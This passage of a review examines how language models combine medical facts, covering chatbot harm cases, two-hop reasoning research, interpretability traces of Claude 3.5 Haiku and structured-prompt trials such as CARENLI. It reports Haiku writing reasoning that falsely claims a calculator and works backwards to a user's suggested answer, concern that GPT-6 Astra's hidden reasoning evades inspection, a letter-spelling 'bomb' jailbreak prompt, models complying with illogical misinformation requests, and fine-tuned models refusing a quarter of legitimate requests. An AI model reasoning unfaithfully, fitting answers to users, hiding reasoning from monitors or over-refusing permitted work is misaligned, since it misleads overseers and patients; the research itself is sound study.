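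The doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This doesn't show that the man received the same answer, since replies vary and depend on what the user wrote earlier.

If the reply he received was similar, the model stated a fact but omitted the limit that made it safe, and the man wrongly inferred that the fact applied to his diet. If he instead said that he wanted to replace the salt in his food, and ChatGPT still offered bromide, the model drew the wrong conclusion. The surviving evidence is not enough to tell which happened. The doctors call the case an example of both "scientific inaccuracies" and "decontextualized information", and the second description better fits what they know.

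*After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* reports that a journalist later tried a similar question on a newer free version of ChatGPT. The chatbot first asked what the goal was, which the doctors noted the older version had not done. One informal attempt is weak evidence of a lasting improvement, but asking about the purpose is the right approach when a fact is safe to act on only in some contexts.

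### How often advice leads to harm

A case report can show that harm happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. Studies of patients who used a triage tool come closer to measuring a rate. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%, and none of its studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. However, the studies defined under-triage differently, and tools built for primary care may behave differently from general chatbots. Advice also helps or harms people only if they follow it, and in one study, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies didn't visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

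People sometimes act on what chatbots tell them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports a survey of about 5,600 US adults by West Health and Gallup, in which one in four used chatbots for health information. Of these users, 14% said information or advice from AI had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider. That corresponds to about 14 million people. Skipping a visit harms only those who needed it, and a survey of this kind can't measure how many did.

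## How models combine facts internally

ChatGPT Health recognised a warning sign in an asthma patient's blood test but still advised an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. A model's answer can show such a mismatch but not its cause. Researchers study the cause by asking models questions that need only two facts, and some examine the calculations inside a model while it answers. Most of this work uses general knowledge, such as songs and capital cities, because it is easy to check whether a model has each fact.

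### Two-hop questions and the compositionality gap

To answer a *two-hop question*, a model has to find one fact and use it to look up another. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ask for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, is the *bridge*.

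Drug interactions often have the same structure. The antibiotic clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down many drugs. One of them is simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. A patient who takes both can build up too much simvastatin, which may damage the muscles. The enzyme is the bridge, and a tester can ask three questions:

- Which enzyme does clarithromycin block?
- What happens to the level of simvastatin when a drug blocks CYP3A4?
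- What happens to the level of simvastatin when a patient starts clarithromycin?

The *compositionality gap* is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers both single questions correctly. Suppose a researcher asks about 100 pairs of drugs and gets these invented results:

| | Combined question right | Combined question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
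| Both single questions right | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| At least one single question wrong | 3 | 17 | 20 |

The gap is 28/80, or 35%. Asking only the combined questions would show an accuracy of 55%, but not that the model had both facts in 28 of its 45 errors.

Guessing can make the gap look too small. If the only choices are that the level rises or stays the same, a model that guesses whenever it can't combine the facts will be right about half the time. The 28 errors would then mean about 56 failures to combine the facts, and the true gap would be about 70%. Memorization can also make the gap look too small. Warnings about taking clarithromycin with simvastatin are common, so a model may have learned the interaction directly and answer correctly without using the facts about the enzyme.

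This design separates knowledge from inference more cleanly than the paired probes of Jullien and colleagues, because neither single question contains the conclusion. The true statements in their probes already applied the medical rule to the patient.

### Results from 2022 to 2026

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for how often models fail to combine facts they can recall separately. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic facts. Larger models recalled more of the individual facts but were no better at combining the ones they recalled. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed the gap in newer models, using tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author.

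In 2024, several groups studied whether models can combine facts without writing any intermediate steps, with mixed results. According to Balesni and colleagues, Sohee Yang and others found that success varied greatly between subjects, and Eden Biran and others found that models often identified the intermediate answer linking the facts but then didn't use it.

Small models still show a large gap between recalling single facts and combining them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of two facts. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single questions correctly, but only 12 of the 20 combined questions in one wording (a 40% gap) and 14 in another (a 30% gap). The models typically stopped at the bridge, the intermediate answer that links the two facts. For example, the answer to a question about the capital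 of Hamlet's country was "Denmark". A medical equivalent would be to name the enzyme when a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together.

The gap between knowing facts and combining them can be smaller in other tests. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that for up to 18% of two-hop questions, the model answered both parts correctly but failed to answer the full question.

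A small model may fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains all of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with three short sentences giving people's birth years, three saying that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question about one birth year. No model with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing among the three years. The largest models of the usual design reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Many patients also surround the important facts with other details in their messages to chatbots.

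The strongest models of 2026 can do far more without written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, without chain of thought. The researchers roughly estimated that the model's success rate fell to 50% on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, though they considered anything from 8 minutes to an hour possible. Based on models released up to April 2026, they had predicted that this figure might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra improved clearly on tasks that require one step after another, including those where each fact is needed to look up the next. The tasks weren't medical, but the result suggests that failure to do two reasoning steps without writing them out probably isn't a permanent limit of language models.

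### What writing out the steps changes

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. Each time a transformer adds a word or piece of a word, it passes the text through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. To answer the clarithromycin question immediately, a model that relies on the enzyme has to identify CYP3A4 in a lower layer and retrieve its effect on simvastatin in a higher one. It can't do this if the layers that hold the simvastatin fact come before the one where it identifies the enzyme.

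A model can combine two facts more easily if it writes down the intermediate step. Once it has written "clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4", the enzyme's name is part of the text, and the next pass through the layers can start from it. The model then needs two simple lookups instead of having to connect the facts internally. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the written steps to a scratchpad for intermediate results.

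The order in which facts are stored across the layers can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues argue that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, a pair would be in the right order half the time, so accuracy should be at least about 50%. In their main experiment it was no better than chance. They also trained a model in stages that put the first fact of each chain in lower layers and the second in higher ones, and it still couldn't combine them without writing out the intermediate step.

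Even when a model answers correctly, the intermediate facts don't always become readable in its layers before the final answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) decoded the internal states of GPT-J and Llama 3 at the last word of questions they had answered correctly. In Llama 3's three-hop questions, the final answer was readable from about layer 5 on average, but the two intermediate facts only from about layers 15 and 18. A strict step-by-step process at that word would produce the opposite order. The models may have done some of the work at earlier words or used direct associations, so a correct answer alone is weak evidence that a model combined the facts step by step.

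### Facts from separate documents

In their main experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught facts about invented people to four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Because the facts were new, no model could have memorised the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

For 450 of the 693 chains, training included the combined question, so the models could learn how to answer it. For the other 243, training included only the individual facts. The models learned these facts and combined them well when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

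Llama 3 8B had some success combining the two facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The researchers tentatively suggest that "Russ" helps to predict "Showing" directly when the facts share a document, but helps to predict only "Hay" when they are in separate documents. If so, the success with shared documents may partly reflect a learned association between the two ends of the chain rather than a silent inference.

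Medical texts often mention both drugs in a well-known dangerous pair. They are much less likely to mention one patient's exact combination of age, kidney function and six prescriptions. A model that relies on associations between terms that appear in the same documents could therefore warn correctly about a well-known interaction but miss an unusual one that follows from facts it can state just as accurately.

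Another experiment by Balesni and colleagues is closer to medical advice because it mixed new facts with familiar ones. They taught Llama 3 8B new facts about fictional people, such as someone's favourite programming language, and asked about real properties of that language, such as who created it. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the combined questions without written steps. It therefore combined the facts in roughly three of every ten cases in which it had both (20/65), a gap of about 70%. The correct answers are still good evidence that the model can combine facts without writing out the steps, because no text about these people existed before the experiment.

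In a chatbot conversation, the patient's details are in the prompt and the drug facts come from training. Combining them should be easier than recalling both from training, provided the model connects those details with the right facts.

### Finding the bridge without using it

Balesni and colleagues suspect that models learn the bridge's two roles separately. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an answer, but to find Hay's birthplace, it has to use "Hay" to start a new lookup. The internal form that works for the first purpose may not work for the second.

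Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this problem in an eight-layer transformer, small enough to analyse closely. They trained it from scratch on invented symbols. The training data included every individual fact, but only some of those facts also appeared in two-fact chains. The researchers then tested the model on new chains.

The model learned to complete new chains if their second fact came from the group used for training chains. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model failed no matter how long it trained, even though it had usually identified the bridge (the entity linking the two facts) by the fifth layer. Late in training, the model often still reached the right answer when researchers replaced its internal representation of the bridge with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. The representation was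 general enough to reuse, but the higher layers couldn't always use it.

Zhang and colleagues trace this to how the model learns single facts. When it learns one, the lower layers find the answer and the higher layers only turn it into output, so the higher layers aren't trained to start from the bridge and look up something else. Extra training on this second lookup substantially improved performance on the failed chains. A *looped* design, which sends the intermediate result through the same layers again, also helped.

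*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure in a set of 100,000 people. The models answered single questions with up to 97% accuracy about people whom the researchers had left out of two-hop training. But in most settings they rarely combined facts about those people correctly, for example to give the birthday of someone's friend, even when they had answered both parts correctly.

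These experiments explain how a model can store two facts but fail to combine them. They don't establish how often this happens in a commercial chatbot, which is trained on far more varied text and can usually write out intermediate steps before answering.

### Tracing an answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024 by their employer, Anthropic. The model's individual units are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates part of Haiku's calculations with 30 million *features*. Many of these correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or pregnancy. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features activated which others in producing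 the next word. They then checked the trace by suppressing or boosting features in Haiku itself.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This replacement is the strongest evidence of an intermediate step, because if Haiku had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state should not have produced the new state's capital.

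In another example, Haiku received a prompt to join the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Haiku spelled the word correctly, but the trace showed separate processes for the letters and no representation of the whole word. The model could treat it as a word with a meaning only after writing it. Even then, it began to answer before refusing, because it did not immediately connect "bomb" with the instruction to explain how to make one. Writing an intermediate result makes it available to the model, but the model may still not use it.

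### A traced diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a medical answer. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. Haiku had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances.

That is a good question if the doctor suspects preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. These features in turn activated features for other signs of the condition, including visual problems. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, which a doctor might also consider as possible diagnoses, were active too.

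When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's most likely question changed to one about decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. Its unstated diagnosis was therefore influencing which question it asked.

Another medical trace was less clear. A 45-year-old man had worsening breathlessness, fatigue and swollen ankles, and Haiku asked about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from his symptoms. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also supported the question, but they received only weak input from the description. Chest pain can help distinguish the two conditions, but the researchers couldn't determine whether the model had compared them or just followed a general association between heart trouble and chest pain.

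The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples are successes. The replacement model copies Haiku imperfectly and does not capture how Haiku directs its attention from one part of the text to another. That gap matters in medicine because a model can err by failing to connect a kidney value with a prescription later in the text. The traces show that real intermediate steps sometimes occur, but not how often.

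### Whether models lack composable representations

Jullien and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from their clinical inference benchmark. They argue that current models lack "structured, composable internal representations", meaning internal versions of concepts, such as a drug, a dose and a kidney condition, that a model can combine in new ways. They propose building systems with separate parts for knowledge and reasoning.

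In one item, a 52-year-old man has had a blocked, crusty nose, fatigue and muscle pain for several months. The required conclusion is that he needs urgent outpatient evaluation, because the symptoms could come from a rare and dangerous inflammation of the blood vessels. The researchers say the models failed because they never activated this disease as a possibility, but the evidence comes entirely from outputs. The disease may have been active but had too little influence on the answer, or the model may have taken it into account and still rejected that conclusion as too strong. A trace like the one for preeclampsia could help distinguish these explanations.

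The two-hop experiments give the claim some support. Their results depend heavily on whether two facts came from the same document and whether a fact had already served as the second step of a chain. Neither should matter if models had fully composable representations. The small models that know all the facts but still miss many of the combinations also fit the claim.

Other results contradict the general claim. Haiku's representation of Texas was composable in the required sense, because researchers could replace it with the one for California and the model then gave the right capital. Llama 3 combined new facts about fictional people with older knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' small transformer, the representation of the bridge was reusable, and the failure occurred in the higher layers that had to use it. The evidence better supports the claim that models form composable representations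 of some concepts but use them unreliably.

Difficulty combining facts without writing out the steps is also a poor explanation for the benchmark's results. Writing out the steps largely solved the problem in the experiments with fictional people but barely helped in the clinical benchmark. A question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse identifies which fact to find next, whereas the metformin item includes no question about kidney function. A model can write many steps about metformin's benefits without reaching the contraindication. It may have trouble choosing which facts to combine, and the disputed labels also lower the scores.

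A model can use both memorisation and reasoning on the same question, as Haiku did when it used a learned shortcut and an intermediate step for the same answer. How well models combine facts also depends on the kind of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Without writing out the intermediate answer, the best models correctly answered about 80% of the questions whose parts they knew when that intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

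How well a model combines medical facts probably varies as much, depending on the intermediate fact that links them. A model may move easily from a well-known drug to its class but have trouble moving from a laboratory value to a stage of disease. A single score for "medical reasoning" would not show this difference. The drop in scores on altered exam questions is also consistent with uneven ability, since a model could reason through some questions and rely on familiar answers for others.

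### Whether written reasoning records how the model reached its answer

A chain of thought can help a model reach an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Researchers call a chain *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with its internal steps in three calculations.

In one example, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace of its internal computation confirmed that it worked this out from the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the trace contained no sign of a real calculation.

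The remaining case is the most worrying for medical advice. Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer as 4. The trace showed that Haiku divided 4 by 5 and then presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Its written steps appeared to lead to the user's answer, but Haiku had worked backwards from that answer to produce them.

A patient who writes "I'm sure this is just a migraine" also supplies a conclusion. A model could produce reasons to fit that conclusion, and its explanation would look like an independent assessment. None of the work cited here traced this process in a medical case, and the cosine example is artificial. Still, GPT-4o readily adopted a false conclusion about cancer drugs when the prompt attributed it to the model, which shows that suggestions can strongly affect medical answers.

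A model's written reasoning is most useful as a record when the model can't solve the problem without it. If each step depends on the text of the one before, the text has to contain much of the work. This argument gets weaker as models get better at reasoning without writing. A model that can do tasks of 15 minutes or more without writing out its reasoning can certainly make some two-step medical inferences without mentioning them.

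This became a public dispute when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which repeats internal calculations before producing text, and experts' fears that this makes a model's reasoning harder to inspect. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), he had also co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report when models reason less in visible text. The looped transformer of Zhang and colleagues makes it plausible that repeated calculation helps a model combine facts without writing out the steps, but it has only eight layers and can't establish the cause of Astra's gains.

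The presence of a statement in a model's chain of thought is better evidence than its absence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, tracks cases in which the model writes about how a test will grade or reward it. Finding such a passage is good reason for concern, but finding none is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. A correction to the document six days after publication warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

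When a model gives medical advice, its written reasoning can reveal a false fact or an invalid step, and a reader can reject the argument whether or not it produced the answer. If the argument is sound, the reader can be less sure that the model relied on it. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the answer the user suggested, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning arrived at whatever number the user had proposed, while in the square root problem it always ended at the correct value. A tester could similarly change the diagnosis a patient suggests, keep the symptoms fixed, and see whether the model's reasons change to fit.

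## Trials of structured prompts

In the experiments with invented people, models that failed to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step usually succeeded once they could write it out. A better instruction might therefore be enough to prevent some wrong medical conclusions, without new training. The simplest instruction is a general request to think step by step. A *structured prompt* specifies the steps or checks the model must carry out, such as comparing a patient's dose with the standard one.

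### A request to think step by step

The most favourable result comes from the hallucination project whose physicians attributed most of the remaining errors to causal or temporal reasoning. The researchers gave 11 models seven tests. In three, the model had to assess a suggested answer that might be wrong, notice that no option was right, or recognise a nonsensical question. In the other four, it had to give details of published papers, such as the title for a given index number.

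Asking for a chain of thought significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, though this figure doesn't measure how large the reductions were. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%, which eliminated about three quarters of its errors.

The same request raised scores on the clinical inference benchmark by only three percentage points. In the detailed scores of Jullien and colleagues, almost all of this gain came from the causal items, which improved by 12 points on average. The average for each of the other three families changed by less than two points. The causal gain is also the hardest to interpret, because the answer key for those items is in doubt.

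*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* found that telling models to reason step by step first, rather than to give only the final answer, lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models tested (86.3%). The 87 tasks came from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, and DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1. The other 13 models improved by at most 2.2 points. The researchers repeated the comparison on four models with other wordings of both instructions, and the direction of the effect stayed the same.

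### Why the results differ

Many of the clinical text tasks ask a model to find or label something already in the text, such as a drug with its dose and schedule. These tasks need little inference, and the model can lose or alter a detail in every extra sentence it writes. The researchers found that performance fell more as the reasoning got longer. GPT-4o lost about 5% with the shortest chains and 15% with the longest. Harder questions tend to produce longer chains, but performance on the same questions declined much less when the model answered directly.

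Numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations were more common in reasoning chains that ended in a wrong answer. This matters for medical advice because a model receives a patient's kidney function as an abbreviation and a number. An expert reviewer also found cases in which a model treated a past illness as a current one.

Part of the loss may come from the format of the answers. One analysis included only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time with a chain of thought, which implies that other models often failed to produce an answer the software could read. Reasoning models already work through a problem without being asked, so for them the comparison tests only the effect of requesting more written reasoning. Qwen3-32B lost 6.6 points with its thinking mode on and 6.5 with it off.

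Worked examples seem to help more on these tasks. *BRIDGE* (2025), which introduced the task collection, found that including five randomly chosen examples in the prompt significantly improved performance. Unlike a request to think, examples show a model what form of answer the test requires.

Chain-of-thought prompting can also worsen models' judgement under uncertainty. In a script concordance test, the test-taker says how much a new finding should raise or lower the likelihood of a diagnosis, and is scored on agreement with a panel of experts. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, chain-of-thought prompting lowered models' scores on such tests, and reasoning models were systematically overconfident.

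These results are compatible. Pausing to reason helps when a model might accept a false premise too quickly, as in the tests with nonsensical questions, but it helps less when the model must copy details accurately. In the metformin case, a general request does not include an instruction to check the patient's kidneys.

### How CARENLI divides the work

Jullien and colleagues designed CARENLI, the main method in their September 2025 follow-up, to supply that missing direction. They argue that models apply the same loose way of reasoning to every problem, while different problems need different rules. CARENLI therefore splits each answer among four roles, each with its own instructions.

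The *planner* assigns each item to one of the benchmark's four families, based on the premise and the statement. It doesn't assess whether the statement is true. If an item seems to fit several families, the planner follows a fixed order of priority.

The *solver* then applies the rules for that family. For causal claims, it must look for a comparison group. For a prescription, it lists the drug, dose, schedule and patient details and checks whether the combination is acceptable. When sources conflict, it ranks objective measurements highest, followed by diagnostic criteria, observations, interpretations and the patient's own report. For risk, it weighs how likely each event is against how much harm it would do.

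A *verifier* checks the solver's answer for unsupported facts and broken rules. If the verifier finds a fault, the *refiner* makes the smallest edit that corrects it and gives the final label.

### Fludarabine, step by step

The solver's rules helped in the case of the fludarabine overdose. With an ordinary chain of thought, DeepSeek R1 had endorsed the statement that this treatment should bring remission and prolong survival.

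Under the rules for prescriptions, DeepSeek R1 first listed the drug, the dose (120 mg per square metre of body surface daily) and the duration (14 days). It then recalled the standard course of 25 mg per square metre daily for five days. The prescribed daily dose is 4.8 times the standard, and the total over the whole course is about 13 times the standard (1,680 mg per square metre instead of 125). The model noted only that the dose was about five times too high and the course too long. It concluded that the regimen would cause severe toxicity and chose "contradiction".

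The decisive step was recalling the standard dose. The model had evidently learned this fact, but the ordinary prompt didn't elicit it. This is good evidence that some failures on the benchmark occur because the model doesn't recall a relevant fact unless asked for it, and that a checklist can prevent them. A dispute over labels can't explain the improvement, because the first answer said a massive overdose was likely to work.

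In another item, a 55-year-old man has severe back pain, numbness in the area that would touch a saddle, weak legs and trouble passing urine. These are warning signs of cauda equina syndrome, in which pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine can cause lasting paralysis. DeepSeek R1 had to rate its agreement with the statement that he needs an emergency MRI scan. With an ordinary chain of thought, it wrote that a scan could help "but it is not certain" and answered "neutral". Under the rules for risk, it considered what would happen if doctors missed the condition and agreed that the scan was urgent.

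### Results on 80 items

Jullien and colleagues tested CARENLI on 20 items per family with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They compared it with ordinary prompts and with a version that bypassed the planner, in which they supplied the correct family. The table gives the average percentage of required labels for the four models, with Gemini's score in parentheses.

| Family | Direct | Chain of thought | CARENLI | CARENLI, family supplied |
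|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 42 (68) | 49 (68) | 74 (98) | 88 (90) |
| Compositional grounding | 14 (13) | 10 (8) | 32 (48) | 56 (60) |
| Epistemic verification | 22 (21) | 25 (25) | 73 (80) | 70 (75) |
| Risk state abstraction | 37 (36) | 30 (31) | 67 (81) | 51 (90) |

The average score over all four families was 29% with the direct prompt, 28% with a chain of thought and about 62% with CARENLI's specific rules. The gain in percentage points was smallest on compositional items, which include the metformin and fludarabine cases. GPT-4o reached only 18% on them and GPT-4o-mini 14%.

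Each family has 20 items, so one item changes a score by five percentage points, and small differences in the table mean little. Some of the larger differences are also doubtful because the paper's tables contradict each other.

### What the verifier and the refiner contributed

Jullien and colleagues write that the verifier detected faulty answers reliably and that refinement then corrected many of them, but their table offers no evidence that the verifier could spot errors. They count the verifier as right when it approves a correct answer or flags a wrong one. Its accuracy in the table is identical to the solver's accuracy before refinement in all 32 combinations of model, family and condition. A verifier that approved every answer would get the same figures. The refiner changed many answers, however, so the verifier can't have approved them all, and the table probably repeats the solver's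 scores by mistake.

The text also reports that refinement raised accuracy on epistemic items by up to 39 percentage points. But in the tables, 39.3% is the share of GPT-4o-mini's answers that the refiner changed, and the model's accuracy stayed at 64.0%. Refinement raised none of the 32 scores and lowered 14.

The largest drops occurred on risk items when the researchers supplied the family. DeepSeek R1 fell from 100% to 50%, GPT-4o from 70% to 35% and GPT-4o-mini from 60% to 30%. But a separate table shows that the refiner changed none of these answers. All three scores fell by exactly half, which suggests a counting error. If the scores before refinement are correct, the average in the bottom right cell of the table above should be 80%, not 51%.

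CARENLI's benefit therefore comes from the solver's rules. The evidence for the two later stages is too inconsistent to show that they help.

### Choosing the wrong rules

The researchers conclude that the planner is the main bottleneck. It assigned only 63% of items to the right family on average, and it often misassigned items to the causal family, including nearly a quarter of the risk items and a fifth of the epistemic ones.

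DeepSeek R1's results on compositional items fit this explanation. It recognised 56% of them and scored 48%, and when the researchers supplied the family, it scored 90%. Gemini's results don't fit, because it recognised 92.2% of the items but got only 48% right, and supplying the family raised this to 60%. Even if Gemini had failed every item it misclassified, a 60% success rate on the rest would have given it about 55%. Most of its errors on these items occurred after it had chosen the correct rules.

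This matters outside the benchmark, where a patient's question rarely belongs to a single family. Whether to stop a drug can depend on its dose, the reliability of a test result and the danger of stopping. Jullien and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a planner that can call several solvers.

### Reasoning rules that also teach the labels

Besides guiding the inference, the solver's instructions for causal items specify the label "contradiction" for an unsupported causal claim. The benchmark's own definition would make such a claim "neutral", as with the wound-healing item. A careful model with an ordinary prompt would therefore be marked wrong for answering "neutral", whereas CARENLI gives it the expected label. Some of Gemini's rise from 68% to 98% may come from this instruction rather than from a better understanding of causes.

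In one of the paper's examples, the premise lists side effects in 12 patients, all mild or moderate, and the statement is that the drug "was effective and well tolerated". The structured answer is "neutral", on the grounds that the side effects support the claim that the drug was well tolerated but nothing supports the claim that it was effective. Jullien and colleagues present this as a success, although the template for causal items requires "contradiction".

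The results for misclassified items support the same conclusion. When the planner sent an epistemic item to the wrong solver, models still gave the required label 68% to 75% of the time, far more often than with ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that even the wrong rules impose useful discipline, which is possible because under every set of rules the model needs evidence before accepting a claim. But if rules for another kind of problem work nearly as well, much of the gain probably comes from what the prompts share, including an explanation of when to use each label.

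The researchers could separate these effects by giving the models the definitions of the labels without any reasoning procedure and measuring how much of the gain remains. They could also ask the models for advice in ordinary words and have doctors judge it, since a correct label doesn't help a patient who receives an overdose.

The test items also fit the rules unusually closely. The researchers made the 40 additional items from the same templates as the original 40, and they wrote the solver's instructions from the theory behind those templates. The study therefore shows that models can follow rules on problems written to fit them, but not that the rules would help with prescriptions from real records. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because in the medication reviews in English general practice, gpt-oss-120b recommended restarting heart drugs in a very frail woman even though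 its prompt contained a rule against it.

### Requests that assume a false difference between drugs

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested much shorter instructions on a problem that depends on a single fact. Many drugs have both a brand name and a generic name. Tylenol, for example, is a brand of acetaminophen, so it makes no sense to ask why one is safer than the other. The group had already shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly, and that result serves the same purpose as a paired probe.

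For each of 50 drugs, the researchers asked for a letter warning people that the brand-name version had new side effects and advising them to take the generic version instead. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter every time. Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47 of the 50 drugs, and Llama 3 70B wrote it least often, but still in more than half of cases.

The researchers then added two hints, separately and together. One gave the model permission to refuse, and the other emphasised that it should first recall how the brand and generic names relate. With permission alone, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 refused 32. With both hints, each refused 47 (94%) and correctly explained that the names refer to the same drug, while Llama 3 70B refused 46 and GPT-4o-mini refused 31.

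The models already had the fact, and a sentence or two of instruction got the larger ones to use it. However, the second hint names the fact that exposes the error. The paper's discussion describes this hint as telling the models that the two names refer to the same drug, in which case the models didn't need to recall anything. Chen and colleagues concede that this approach doesn't scale, because someone has to know in advance which fact each request overlooks. Patients can't be expected to supply the hint, because they wouldn't send the request if they knew the fact.

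### The cost of refusing too often

All 50 requests in the prompting experiment were illogical, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the right reason for refusing, which is evidence that they had recognised the problem. With both hints, however, Llama 3 8B refused 33 requests without explaining what was wrong, compared with one before.

Chen and colleagues did test valid requests, but only on two models they had fine-tuned on 300 examples of illogical requests with good refusals. After this training, GPT-4o-mini's refusals of illogical requests about unfamiliar cancer drugs rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason in 79% of cases. But when the researchers made 20 legitimate requests, such as a letter about a real drug recall, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with 12. The researchers describe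 this as a good balance and note that the models always gave a reason. Refusing a quarter or more of legitimate requests is still a substantial drawback, although 20 unusual requests are too few to give a precise rate.

A small rate of false alarms can outweigh a safeguard's benefit when illogical requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests are illogical, a safeguard that stops 94% of them but also blocks 25% of the valid ones would prevent about nine bad answers and block about 248 good ones. The researchers never tried the prompts in this study on valid requests, so nobody knows how many they would block.

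The same gap affects a test of an even shorter instruction, described in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom or test, then added a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. With the caution, the share of answers that elaborated on the invented detail fell from 66% to 44% across six models, and from 53% to 23% for GPT-4o. Since every case contained an invented term, these figures can't show whether the caution also made models doubt real ones.

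*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) measures both safety and helpfulness. It compares a standard prompt with one that makes the model consider whether it has enough evidence, using four model configurations set to reason at length. The improvement in safety depended on who judged the answers, and the loss of helpfulness varied between models. An instruction that makes one model safer may therefore make another less helpful without making it much safer.

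### Prompts modelled on a doctor's method

Other researchers have tried to improve diagnosis by prompting models to work through a case as a doctor would. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reviews three earlier trials, which had mixed results. Savage and others wrote prompts that imitated different styles of medical reasoning, including intuitive and Bayesian ones, and found no consistent gain in accuracy, particularly for stronger models. Sonoda and others had models organise the clinical information in radiology cases before making a diagnosis, which worked better than an ordinary chain of thought. Shao and Zhang added a check between a preliminary and a final diagnosis. The check improved accuracy moderately in some models, made answers more consistent and reduced several kinds of reasoning error.

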